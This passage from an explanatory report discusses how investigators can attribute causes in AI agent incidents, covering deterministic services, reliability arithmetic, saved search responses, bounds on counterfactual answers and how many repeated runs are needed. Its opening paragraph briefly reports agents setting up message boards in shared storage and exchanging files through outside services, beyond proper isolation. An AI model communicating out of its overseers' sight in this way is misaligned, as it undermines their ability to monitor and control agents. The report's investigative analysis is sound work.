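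What would have happened without the main message board also has more than one answer. Agents had set up a different board in the same storage system about five hours earlier. If the main board's founder had never started it, the other agents might have gathered on the earlier one. Properly isolating the agents' storage would have prevented both boards, although some agents also exchanged files through outside services.

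### Making the environment deterministic

One response is to change the environments. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, a position paper from the online marketplace company Alibaba, argue that developers should give agents deterministic services. They set four conditions:

- Repeated queries give consistent results within a stated period.
- The service ranks results by relevance, without random shuffling.
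- The agent can check each result against an independent record, such as the actual stock.
- The service responds within a stated time.

Ding and Wang's main argument is about reliability. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability δ, then all k steps succeed with probability δᵏ. A six-step purchase succeeds 53 percent of the time when δ is 0.9, and 26 percent when δ is 0.8. They accept that this is standard arithmetic, and propose that services measure and publish δ much as they now publish their uptime.

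The calculation leaves out retries. If the agent notices its failures and gets two independent attempts at each step, the 53 percent rises to 94 percent (0.99⁶). Ding and Wang reply that delays, costs and limits on requests keep the number of retries small. They also outline an experiment to test the effect by feeding agents wrong tool results at different rates.

δ is the wrong measure for causal tracing because, as Ding and Wang point out, it measures whether results are correct, not whether they repeat. A search that always returned the withdrawn refund policy would have a δ of zero, but an investigator could replay it perfectly. Tracing depends mainly on Ding and Wang's first condition, and even that condition lets results change once the stated period ends. Meeting all four conditions would not undo a payment or stop customers from reacting to it.

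Determinism also has drawbacks for users and new sellers. Search services shuffle results partly to give users variety, and new sellers benefit when a marketplace sometimes shows them by chance. Ding and Wang acknowledge that stable rankings would favour established sellers. They suggest keeping the usual interface for people and offering a separate, stable one to agents.

A stricter option is to save a fixed copy of everything. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), whose benchmark uses a commercial search service, acknowledges that its runs can't be reproduced exactly and recommends saving the raw search responses for later replay. But saved responses cover only the searches already made. Offline copies of websites are also inevitably incomplete, according to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), because so many sites generate their pages on demand.

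The larger drawback is that an experiment on a copy directly shows only how the copy behaves. Suppose an investigator reruns the refund agent in a simulated shop, makes it refuse the refund, and finds that the simulated customer accepts the decision. The result may be exactly reproducible, but it depends on how someone programmed the customer. To apply it to the real shop, the investigator must separately argue that whatever the copy leaves out makes no difference. That is easy to argue if the question is whether the agent would have paid after reading the current policy, but much harder if the question is whether refusing would have cost the shop more than 20 in lost sales.

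### What an investigator can still report

When the exact answer can't be known, the available data may still put bounds on it. In the example with the vendor's hidden servers, the old policy ranked first in 30 of 100 searches with the original wording and in 5 of 100 with the word "current". At most 5 of those 30 searches would still have ranked it first with the new wording, so the chance that the word would have fixed any one of them is between 25/30, or 83 percent, and 100 percent. The only assumption about the servers is that their mix stays the same.

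Bounds also help when search results are missing. Suppose an investigator tests a new prompt on 100 recorded complaints. In 70 of them, the agent makes the same searches as before, so the recorded results still apply, and it pays 42 of those complaints. In the other 30, it writes a search that nobody has run, so the investigator can't tell whether it would pay. The payment rate with the new prompt is between 42 percent, if the agent would pay none of those 30, and 72 percent, if it would pay all of them. If the order of two events is unknown, the investigator can work out the effect under each order and report both.

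Averages need enough runs under comparable conditions. *RMSWeb* ran all its models within the same period because scores drift as websites change. An investigator can also alternate runs with and without the change, so that any drift affects both about equally. The result describes the average effect during that period and may not hold a month later.

Schulte and colleagues suggest seven or eight repetitions as a starting point, but so few runs give only a rough estimate of a rate. With 8 runs, the margin of error on a rate near 50 percent is about 35 points. It falls to about 14 points with 50 runs and to 10 points with 96. *Ask Again* (2026) used 50 runs for each prompt on each search service in each country. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends repeating a measurement until the margin is narrow enough for the decision at hand.

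Some questions will still have no answer, and the investigator should then state that no attribution is available and why. For the refund, the investigator could report that the model read last year's policy before paying. They could add that no attribution to the vendor's index is available because the vendor kept no copy, and that the effect of a refusal on the customer's later orders is undefined until someone specifies how the shop would have refused and who could have responded. They should not score either as zero, because readers would assume that someone had measured the effect and found none.
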